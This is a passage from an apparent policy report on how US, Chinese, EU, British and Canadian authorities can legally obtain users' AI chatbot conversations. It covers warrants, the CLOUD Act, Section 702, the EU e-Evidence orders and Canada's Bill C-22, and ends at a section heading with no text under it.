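Suppose prosecutors in New York suspect one of the Lyon bookkeeper's clients of defrauding American investors. The bookkeeper isn't a suspect, but the prosecutors learn that she uses ChatGPT and want to know what she typed about the client.

An agent would probably start by asking OpenAI to preserve the account, which doesn't require a judge. Section 2703 of the Act, which the US government publishes on its govinfo site as *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, obliges a provider to keep the records it already holds for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agent asks again. If she deletes a chat the next day, OpenAI still has the preserved copy. The agent then has three ways to get the data:

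| Tool | What the government must show | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge | Name, address, session times, IP addresses, type of service, card or bank account number |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The above, plus other account records such as detailed usage logs |
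| Warrant | Probable cause, in a judge's view, to expect evidence of a crime in the account | All of the above, plus prompts, files and answers |

With a subpoena, an agent would learn that an account belongs to a particular user, when she used it and which card she paid with. The agent should need a warrant to read her chats. OpenAI's staff copy the data and send it, so no officer has to visit the company. OpenAI could ask the court to narrow a section 2703(d) order that was unusually large or burdensome. If it complies, the user can't sue it in an American court for doing so.

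The government doesn't have to tell an OpenAI user about a subpoena for her account records or a warrant for her chats. OpenAI can tell her unless prosecutors obtain a gag order under section 2705. A judge can grant one if there is reason to believe that telling her would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or seriously jeopardise the investigation. Justice Department policy generally limits these orders to a year, but prosecutors can ask for more time.

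While a gag order is in force, only the company can object on the user's behalf. In October 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford who studies government access to data, asked in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* whether OpenAI would challenge requests that came with a gag order, and whether it had ever tried to have one lifted.

### Whether prompts are "contents"

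The warrant requirement depends on two assumptions about the Act, which Congress wrote for email and rented computers. The first is that prompts and answers are the "contents" of an electronic communication. The second is that an AI company is one of the two types of business the Act covers, which are services for sending messages and services that store or process data for the public.

Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), argues that exchanges with a hosted AI model are electronic communications and that prompts and answers are their contents. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for over 20 years, although there is no person at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into web forms as contents. A prompt is much the same, and the answer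 also conveys the substance of the exchange.

Pell and Salgado (2026) use the Act's legislative history to support this in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado ran Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years. In a passage Pfefferkorn quotes, they argue that a communication needs no second person, so a prompt to an AI service counts as one.

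The government has acted as if it agrees. Its affidavit for the first known federal warrant to OpenAI cited the Act's rules on contents, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. Under its own policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves it more room to accept something less than a warrant.

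The argument that prompts are contents is convincing, but the Act doesn't require a warrant for all contents. Its text lets investigators use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, with notice to the user, for some messages over 180 days old and some data in storage services. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these exceptions with a single warrant rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that reading a person's stored email without a warrant is unconstitutional, even if the Act allows it. Large providers have generally insisted on warrants since then.

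The Act's rule for storage and processing services covers data only if a company holds it "solely" to provide those services and has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. An AI company that trains its models on users' chats arguably has that authority, so a prosecutor could argue that the rule doesn't cover those chats. No court appears to have settled this question for a chatbot.

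This gap could matter more to the bookkeeper than to an American. The Act protects customers of any nationality, and a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011) that it covered a foreigner's email on American servers. But the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, may not protect the bookkeeper. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that it did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. If the Act doesn't cover the bookkeeper's chats, she might have only the company's policy to rely on, while an American could still rely on the Constitution.

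### Chat logs after Chatrie

In May 2026, the US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal decision on whether users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chatbot histories. The main obstacle to such a right is the third-party doctrine, a Supreme Court rule that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank.

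The Supreme Court weakened that rule on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify everyone whose phone was near a place at a certain time. Google narrowed the results in stages and gave police three names. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of location data from Google was a search. Users had not given up their privacy by letting an app record where they went.

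Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* also applies to chats. The Court compared location history to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat log is closer to a journal than a list of coordinates is. But *Chatrie* concerned only location data, so a defendant would need to combine it with *Warshak*, which dealt with stored messages.

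The question of whether the government needs a warrant for a user's AI conversations has been slow to reach a court because prosecutors generally get one anyway. In *United States v. Kim* in June 2026, a Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The defendant said the search would expose his defence strategy, and the judge left him free to claim legal privilege over particular items later. In another Manhattan case, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. Neither ruling decided whether the government needed a warrant.

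Courts have also not decided whether police may search everyone's chats for a particular prompt. In such a reverse search, investigators know what someone typed and ask the company who typed it. The 2025 warrant to OpenAI was a narrow version, because it described one user by an unusual prompt and the answers to it. A broader request might cover everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain poison, including novelists and worried parents.

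In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held it invalid because no judge supervised how Google and the police narrowed the list. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional general warrants. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the state constitution protects search histories, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Federal courts can also admit evidence on that ground, so a user whose privacy rights were violated can still be convicted.

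Companies have some control over whether reverse searches work. Google moved location history onto users' phones, so a geofence warrant to Google no longer produces results. OpenAI requires that a request "unambiguously identify" the account, but it can change that policy. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, has proposed a statute that would put reverse searches under a judge's supervision and cap the number of people a company may identify.

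Lawyers on a panel reported by the law firm Perkins Coie warned that a chatbot's design may also matter, because a court could decide that a user who connects several plug-ins or AI agents has exposed the data to too many companies to expect privacy.

### Data held outside the United States

In 2013 US agents obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland. The Supreme Court took the case, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Court ruled. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

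American courts generally hold that a company controls data it has the legal right to obtain, and many also hold that it controls data it can obtain in practice. A parent company usually controls data that a subsidiary holds for it. The bookkeeper's contract is with OpenAI Ireland, but a US court could probably still order the American company to produce her chats, even if they were stored in Frankfurt.

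Under the CLOUD Act, US agencies need the same subpoena, order or warrant for data that American companies store abroad as for data stored in the United States. To obtain a user's chats, they would likely need to persuade a judge that the chats probably contain evidence of a crime. The Act does not authorise bulk collection or give intelligence agencies any new power to demand data.

Congress recognised that foreign law might forbid what an American warrant demands. Its findings, in govinfo's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, recommend international agreements as the solution. The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask a court to quash a demand for content on this ground, but only if all of these conditions are met:

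- The provider files within 14 days, unless the government or the court agrees to more time.
- The provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States.
- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement in force and gives providers similar rights.

The judge may then quash the demand only if disclosure would break that country's law and the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge weighs the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's links to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data another way. The provider normally preserves the data but does not have to hand it over while the judge decides.

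The two agreements in force are with Britain (since October 2022) and Australia (since January 2024). They let authorities in one country send orders in serious criminal cases directly to providers in the other, instead of going through government channels. Under the British agreement, US orders may not target people in Britain. But American prosecutors can still serve an ordinary warrant on an American company for a Londoner's chats, and the company would then have to rely on the motion to quash. Even under a gag order, the company may tell the designated British authority that the demand exists.

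France has no such agreement, so OpenAI couldn't use this motion for the bookkeeper. It would have to ask the court to respect French and EU law under older principles of comity, or courtesy between legal systems. The Supreme Court gave these principles limited weight in *Aérospatiale* (1987), holding that a French law against disclosure did not stop American courts from ordering two French companies to produce evidence.

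Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as the treaties under which France and the United States help each other's investigators. A company that obeys an American warrant without going through such an agreement risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it disobeys, an American judge can hold it in contempt.

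Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, including "important reasons of public interest". Europe's data protection authorities read those exceptions narrowly, and the European Commission told the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that treaties were the preferred route. No EU authority is widely known to have fined a company for complying with an American criminal warrant. An American company facing conflicting obligations would therefore probably obey the American judge.

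### When a foreign company is within reach

An American court can order a company to produce anything only if it has jurisdiction over that company. It has jurisdiction over companies headquartered in the United States. For a foreign company, the court looks at its dealings with the country. An office there or substantial business with American customers may be enough, but a website that Americans can merely open usually isn't. The CLOUD Act expressly lets foreign services file the motion to quash, which shows that Congress expected them to receive these demands.

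Mistral is French, but it has an office in California and American customers, so it could receive a U.S. order. A small host in Lyon that runs an open-weight model for local accountants probably could not. If that host rented its servers from Amazon, agents could instead serve a warrant on Amazon, which would have to produce any data it controlled. A French company's American subsidiary can also receive an order, though it may not control its parent's data.

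DeepSeek probably has too small a presence in the United States for a court order to have much effect, but American intelligence agencies can collect data without the company's cooperation.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel American communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification describing how agencies would choose targets and handle data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret, approved the certification for up to a year. Analysts then chose individual targets, usually by email address or phone number, without asking a judge.

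A target had to be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believed to be abroad, and the purpose had to be to gather foreign intelligence. US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. Foreign intelligence includes information about US foreign affairs, so a diplomat or an engineer at an arms company could be targeted without being suspected of a crime. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agency could also collect messages that other people sent to a target.

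The bookkeeper is an unlikely target unless an agency takes an interest in one of her clients or in something she handles for them. But she has no way to check, because directives to providers are classified and outsiders don't know whether any AI company has received one.

The list of companies that had to assist under Section 702 partly overlaps with the services covered by the Stored Communications Act. According to Pervaiz (2026), that Act's definitions also shape Section 702 and the CLOUD Act. If Pfefferkorn is right that AI companies fall within those definitions, the warrant rule limits police access to their users' data, but the companies also become subject to intelligence directives. In 2024 Congress widened the list to include other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants.

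Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, and existing directives stay valid until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), providers keep their legal immunity for complying, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008 the same court enforced a directive issued under an earlier law after that law had lapsed.

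*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the current orders run until 17 March 2027. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden, also a Democrat, opposes renewal without major reforms. Supporters want to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

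If Congress does nothing, then after March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a large improvement for people like the bookkeeper. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

The warrant requirement that Wyden and civil liberties groups want would cover only searches for Americans' communications in the collected data. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Even with this requirement, agents could search for a French user's messages without a warrant.

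### Powers that need no court

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The law for communications companies lets the FBI use these letters to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records if they are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. The law doesn't cover prompts or answers. The company is usually barred from disclosing the letter, but it can ask a court to review both the letter and the ban on disclosure.

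Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection outside the United States. It doesn't let agencies compel companies to help. Agencies instead intercept cables, break into systems or get help from allied governments, and no court approves the targets. Citing documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, the *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the National Security Agency had tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

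American legal orders can therefore reach a foreign provider unless it has few ties to the United States. Even then, the government could collect data from it covertly, whether its offices are in Hangzhou or Lyon. For the bookkeeper, avoiding American companies mainly removes the government's easy route, in which the provider itself retrieves and hands over readable data.

The protections differ sharply by nationality and place:

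| Situation | American at home | Bookkeeper in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Police read chats | Warrant under the Act, probably with constitutional backing | Warrant under the Act; constitutional protection doubtful |
| Section 702 targeting | Forbidden | Allowed for foreign intelligence |
| FBI searches collected data for the person | Internal approval rules; Congress may add a warrant | No warrant, even under the proposed reform |
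| National security letter | The investigation can't rest solely on protected speech | No such limit |
| Targeted collection abroad under Order 12333 | The attorney general must find probable cause that the person is a foreign agent | No such finding |

### Redress for Europeans

The EU generally forbids companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. Its Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance law and the lack of effective remedies for Europeans. President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. The order limits electronic surveillance to listed objectives, requires it to be necessary and proportionate, and creates a complaints procedure. The European Commission then approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. More than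 3,700 organisations take part.

Suppose a US border officer asks the bookkeeper about a client she has discussed only with her chatbot. She suspects surveillance but has no proof. She can complain to the CNIL by explaining which service she used and why she is suspicious, without showing that anyone collected her data. In this respect she is better off than an American suing in an ordinary court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them.

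The CNIL checks her identity and forwards the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the office of the US director of national intelligence. That officer investigates and can order the agencies to delete data or correct a breach. She is always told that the review either found no violation or led to appropriate remediation. She would get this reply whether the agencies had read her chats unlawfully and then deleted them, had read them lawfully, or had never noticed her.

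She has 60 days to take the case to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges from outside the government review it. A special advocate with access to the secret file argues for her interests but can't tell her what is in it. She has to appeal without knowing whether the first review found a violation, and the court replies in the same standard wording. Its decision binds the agencies, but it doesn't award damages. Every five years the US Commerce Department has to check whether officials have declassified information about her case.

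People can therefore use the procedure to trigger an investigation without evidence that the government accessed their data, but they won't learn whether it did. The procedure doesn't cover criminal warrants. It is open to people in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain and Switzerland, but not to users in Brazil or India.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the court upheld the Commission's decision on 3 September 2025. The judges found that the review court's members were protected enough because the attorney general could remove them only for cause, and that review after collection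 was sufficient. But they assessed the law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023. Latombe's appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause, which raised another doubt about the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and argues that the framework has collapsed. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, brought the cases that ended the two earlier arrangements and has said that his lawyers are drafting a new challenge.

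Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official responsible for data flows, told the IAPP Europe Congress, a privacy conference, that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework. She is right that the FTC enforces companies' promises and doesn't supervise intelligence agencies. The noyb article makes a stronger point about the review court, a body within the Justice Department. Its independence rests on an executive order that a president can change, as it did when the Commission approved the framework. *Slaughter* may make this weakness harder to fix, because even a new law might not protect such a body from the president.

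In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of another oversight body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review the complaints procedure each year. Their removal left the board without the quorum it needs to issue reports.

If the EU's Court of Justice annuls the framework, American providers could still receive European data through other legal tools, such as contracts with standard privacy clauses. But companies using those tools would have to assess American surveillance law. The complaints procedure wouldn't end automatically, because it is based on the American order, but the attorney general could withdraw it from Europeans.

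## Access by China, EU states, Britain and Canada

Even if the bookkeeper in Lyon avoided every American company, a government could still read her chats. China could obtain data from DeepSeek, France from Le Chat, and Britain or Canada from a host in London or Toronto. The table compares how these states get data from a provider. The EU column covers criminal investigations only. The Canadian column leaves out Bill C-22, a surveillance bill that was still before Parliament in early December 2026.

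| Question | China | EU states | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders? | Police and state security agencies | A judge or prosecutor | A minister, for interception | A judge, at the request of police |
| Does a judge decide? | No | Yes for chats, not always for account details | A senior judge must approve the minister's decision | Yes |
| Does it reach data abroad? | Yes, if a Chinese company controls it | Yes, if the provider serves the EU | Yes | Yes, according to several courts |
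| Can the provider contest it? | No realistic court route | Yes, on limited grounds | Yes, partly in secret | Yes |
| Can the provider tell the user? | No, in intelligence cases | Normally the authorities do so, sometimes late | No | Yes, unless a judge forbids it |
| What can a foreigner do afterwards? | Complain to a higher authority | Sue in the state that issued the order | Complain to a special tribunal | Complain to a review agency about the intelligence service |

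### China

Critics of Chinese AI services usually point to the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

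Under Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law, police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through "strict" approval procedures, and companies must then cooperate. The agencies approve these requests internally, without a court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about €60,000. Article 36 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official permission.

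Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' personal data in China and may disclose it to public authorities to comply with the law. If a Chinese agency wants the bookkeeper's chats, both the company and the servers are in China. Storing the data elsewhere would not remove the risk, because Chinese law also covers data that Chinese companies hold abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that in eight countries, Chinese companies accounted for all the data-centre investment with a known operator, and that their foreign sites were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. A hospital in Zambia could therefore be exposed without choosing a Chinese app, if its data is held in a data centre run by a Chinese company.

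American officials often read Article 7 as obliging Chinese companies to hand over anything, anywhere. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, reads it more narrowly, as a general statement of duty limited by other provisions that require agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. But he thinks the wording matters less than the lack of outside checks on the agencies. Donald Clarke, another American specialist, made a similar point in 2019 about a legal opinion that the telecoms company Huawei had commissioned in its defence. He argued that limits written into the law don't show that a company could refuse.

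The narrower reading fits the text better, but it offers a foreign user little protection. She would have to learn of a request that the company must keep secret, then find a Chinese court willing to hold a security agency to those limits.

There is little public evidence of actual access by Chinese authorities. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly on the basis of account information from Yahoo's Chinese operation. In 2020 US prosecutors charged a China-based employee of the American video company Zoom with helping Chinese authorities disrupt online meetings about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom said he had also passed on some user data, including data on fewer than ten people outside China. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no proof.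 There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese agency obtaining a foreigner's DeepSeek chats. Because of the secrecy duty, the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be in a country where companies publish figures on government requests.

### EU states

Since 18 August 2026, police and prosecutors in the EU have had a faster way to get data from a provider in another member state. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a European Production Order requires a provider to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30 days. The Regulation applies in every member state except Denmark.

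Suppose a French investigating judge wants to see what the bookkeeper told ChatGPT about a client. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, the judge can send the order straight to OpenAI's designated address in the EU, without the government-to-government request that French police would previously have needed. A judge must issue or approve an order for chats, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A prosecutor can issue or approve an order for account details, whatever the crime.

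According to Conventus Law, the provider's home authorities play no part in most cases, so the Irish authorities may never hear of the order. Home authorities must get notice of an order for chats, and can refuse it on limited grounds, unless the crime took place in the issuing state and the user lives there. The bookkeeper lives in France, so the Irish authorities would not have to be notified of a French order about a crime committed in France. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) says Ireland stores and processes vast quantities of data that investigators elsewhere in the EU may want.

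Foreign companies are also covered if they offer services in the EU, even if they have no EU company or local servers (Clifford Chance, 2026). A provider with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative to receive orders. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover (Bird & Bird, 2026), and the provider and its representative are jointly liable. Small firms are not exempt. But when the system started, many member states had not finished the national rules it depends on. A fine on a company in Hangzhou would also be as hard to collect as any other fine on a company there.

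It is unclear whether the Regulation covers AI services. Apart from telecoms, messaging and domain-name companies, it covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process users' data if storage is a "defining component" of the service. Bird & Bird lists cloud services as covered but leaves out online software for which data storage is not essential. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) describes the test as unclear and predicts case-by-case decisions. ChatGPT and Le Chat keep chat history, uploaded files and saved memories, so a court would probably find that the Regulation covers them. A model that a company reaches through an API, and that deletes each prompt after answering, is more likely to fall outside it.

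American law may also limit foreign access to chats. If AI companies fall under the Stored Communications Act, as Pfefferkorn argues, they generally can't give chats to a foreign government unless it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Other governments have to ask the US Justice Department, which can take months or years, as Senator Wyden (2026) noted in a letter to the administration. OpenAI, unlike Mistral, could raise this conflict within the ten days, and a court in the issuing state would decide whether to uphold the order anyway. French investigators may therefore find the new orders more useful for getting account details from American services than for getting chats.

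The authority that issued the order must tell the user, though it can wait if telling them would harm the investigation. Anyone whose data it obtained, of any nationality, can challenge the order in the courts of the authority's state.

The Regulation does not cover intelligence agencies, which work under national law. In France, the prime minister authorises surveillance after an independent commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion. A judge is normally involved only if the prime minister wants to go ahead against the commission's advice. Residents can ask the commission to check for unlawful surveillance and then go to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. People abroad have weaker rights. Germany gives foreigners more protection than France or the United States does. Its Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the constitutional right to private communications also protects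 foreigners outside Germany from the country's foreign intelligence service. A council of judges now reviews much of that service's surveillance in advance.

### Britain

A British minister issues interception warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and a serving or former senior judge must approve them. The government can serve a warrant on a company abroad. The Act also allows technical capability notices, which require a company to keep the ability to hand over readable data. A notice doesn't demand any particular person's data, but a later warrant may produce nothing if the company lacks that ability. The Act's broad definition of a telecommunications operator probably includes chatbot providers, although no notice to an AI company is publicly known.

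The best-known notice went to Apple. Its Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data even with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 after receiving the notice, and the government refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice existed.

In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. The *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes the new order as limited to users in the UK. Pressure from the US, Apple's home state, therefore helped Americans, but Apple's British customers still don't have iCloud's Advanced Data Protection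 feature.

Apple's first legal challenge ended when the circumstances changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the judges found that confirming it would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't find elsewhere. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. The government says that Apple has helped police for years and that the notice only requires it to remain able to do so.

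The case also shows how little a company can disclose. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a letter from two members of the US Congress about Apple's request to discuss the matter in Washington. Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not Congress.

A foreigner who suspects British surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for free. The claimants in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) include Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. The tribunal once refused to hear complaints from people living abroad, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain is responsible for the privacy of people abroad whose messages it intercepts on British soil. Unlike the American review court, the tribunal can award compensation. If it finds nothing unlawful, it normally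 tells the person only that it has not ruled in their favour, which doesn't reveal whether they were under surveillance.

### Canada

Canadian police generally need a judge's production order to get chats from a provider. In the most important recent case, an Ontario court in April 2024 ordered the French company OVHcloud to produce account information and metadata linked to four IP addresses. Many Europeans choose OVHcloud to keep their data away from foreign governments. The servers in this case were in France, Britain and Australia, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*.

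OVH's parent company argued that it had no offices in Canada and that a French statute barred it from complying. France offered to fast-track a formal request between the two governments. The judge upheld the order anyway in 2025, reasoning that OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada, where its group runs data centres, and that France rarely enforces its statute. OVH appealed. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a lawyer who advises companies on police requests, criticises the ruling because the leading precedent concerned the classified-ads site Craigslist, which had already promised to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVH's parent had refused. That is a strong objection, especially as France was willing to help.

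Canada's Bill C-22 would go further. The House of Commons passed it in June 2026, but the Senate amended it before passing it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, so it has returned to the Commons. Part 1 would let judges order anyone who provides services to the public to hand over subscriber information, which Fasken (2026) calls a broad category. Police would need only reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. Under the bill as introduced (Parliament of Canada), a judge could also authorise police to request account and transmission data, but not content, from a foreign company. Providers would have ten business days to contest a production order.

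Part 2 of Canada's Bill C-22 would let the government require providers to build and maintain the means of giving police access. The bill's definition of an electronic service includes services that create, store or process information, so it almost certainly covers chatbots. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-22 increases risk of surveillance state, government spying* argues that it covers practically any online business in Canada. The public safety minister could order a single provider to add a capability, with the approval of an independent Intelligence Commissioner, and the provider couldn't reveal that the order existed. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) says Part 2 creates no new right to read anything and only ensures that companies can obey orders that existing law allows.

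Under the bill, a provider need not create a "systemic vulnerability", and retention rules could not cover the content of messages. A committee of the House of Commons cut the maximum retention period for metadata from a year to six months and added that a provider need not decrypt users' data unless it supplied the encryption and can reverse it. That exemption would help few chatbot users, because the provider normally holds the keys.

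Senators added a requirement that each obligation be necessary and proportionate, over the government's opposition. They rejected a broader protection for encryption by 49 votes to 13. In *I Obviously Believe It Can*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, points out that the bill's supporters argued both that this protection was unnecessary and that it would obstruct police. He also reports that the messaging service Signal would leave Canada rather than weaken its product to comply, so Canadians could lose access to a foreign service because of the law.

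### Whether a foreign provider is safer for an ordinary resident

A common argument for using a foreign provider accepts that a foreign government may read the data but holds that it can do little with it. It has four premises:

1. A government mostly harms people through their data by acting against them, for example by arresting, taxing or deporting them.
2. It can do this far more easily to people on its own territory.
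3. A foreign provider makes it harder for the user's own government to get the data.
4. The provider's home state will not pass the data on to the user's government.

The first two premises are sound for most people. A French tax inspector can reopen the bookkeeper's accounts, while an official in Beijing would have no interest in them and no power to collect tax. Whether the third holds depends on the provider. Shi Tao used an American company's email service, but its local operation held the records. The OVH ruling and the EU's new orders also let governments demand data from companies with little or no physical presence in the country. French police may find it hardest to get data from DeepSeek, because Article 36 forbids it to comply with their requests without Beijing's permission.

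The difference in exposure is small for a resident whom neither government has any reason to investigate, and she would do better to choose the provider she can get a refund or compensation from. The argument matters more to someone with a specific reason to fear their own government, such as a journalist with confidential sources, and for them it is often but not always right.

An Iranian exile in Lyon fears the Iranian government, which can't arrest her in France but can question her parents or seize her flat in Iran. She should avoid any provider with an owner, office or staff in Iran. Access by the French government may worry her less, unless she fears being sent back. A Chinese exile should be equally wary of DeepSeek. The Zoom case is also a reason to ask American providers where the employees who can access user accounts work.

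A foreign government can hurt a firm with trade secrets, such as a battery maker in Lyon, by passing its designs to a competitor. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. US rules forbid collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, though they allow collection for national security. A domestic provider is usually the better choice for such a firm, since its own state has an interest in its success. That may not hold if the same state owns its main rival.

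Being outside a foreign state protects users only until they travel there. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law also applies to what foreigners do outside Hong Kong. A student in Marseille who uses a Chinese chatbot to draft articles supporting Hong Kong's independence is safe at home but could be arrested on a later trip to Hong Kong. Deleting the chats before she flies won't help if an agency already has a copy. Border officers in many countries can also search a phone that is still logged in to the app, whichever company provides it.

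Using a foreign provider gives people the least protection from their own government when both countries are among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intercepted communications for decades. In 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that Britain's arrangements for receiving data from American agencies had been unlawful until the government disclosed the safeguards, but the ruling did not stop the sharing. A Londoner who picks an American chatbot to avoid British intelligence therefore gains little protection.

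CLOUD Act agreements can also expose people in third countries. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) describes what the lawyer Albert Gidari called "the big interception flaw" in these agreements. A British order to an American provider could intercept a Canadian's communications without Canada's approval. The British agreement generally requires Britain to notify the country where the target lives, except where notice would harm security or an investigation.

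Canada is negotiating its own agreement with Washington, under which Canadian police could demand a Toronto resident's chats directly from OpenAI. Wyden wants the talks to include a ban on surveillance of Americans, because US law does not expressly stop American companies from secretly helping a foreign government spy on Americans. Bill C-22, the *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), would also help foreign states get data from Canada, by letting the justice minister arrange for the enforcement there of their demands for account or transmission data. Americans would then have less reason to choose a Canadian provider to keep those records from the FBI.

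## How often governments ask for AI conversations

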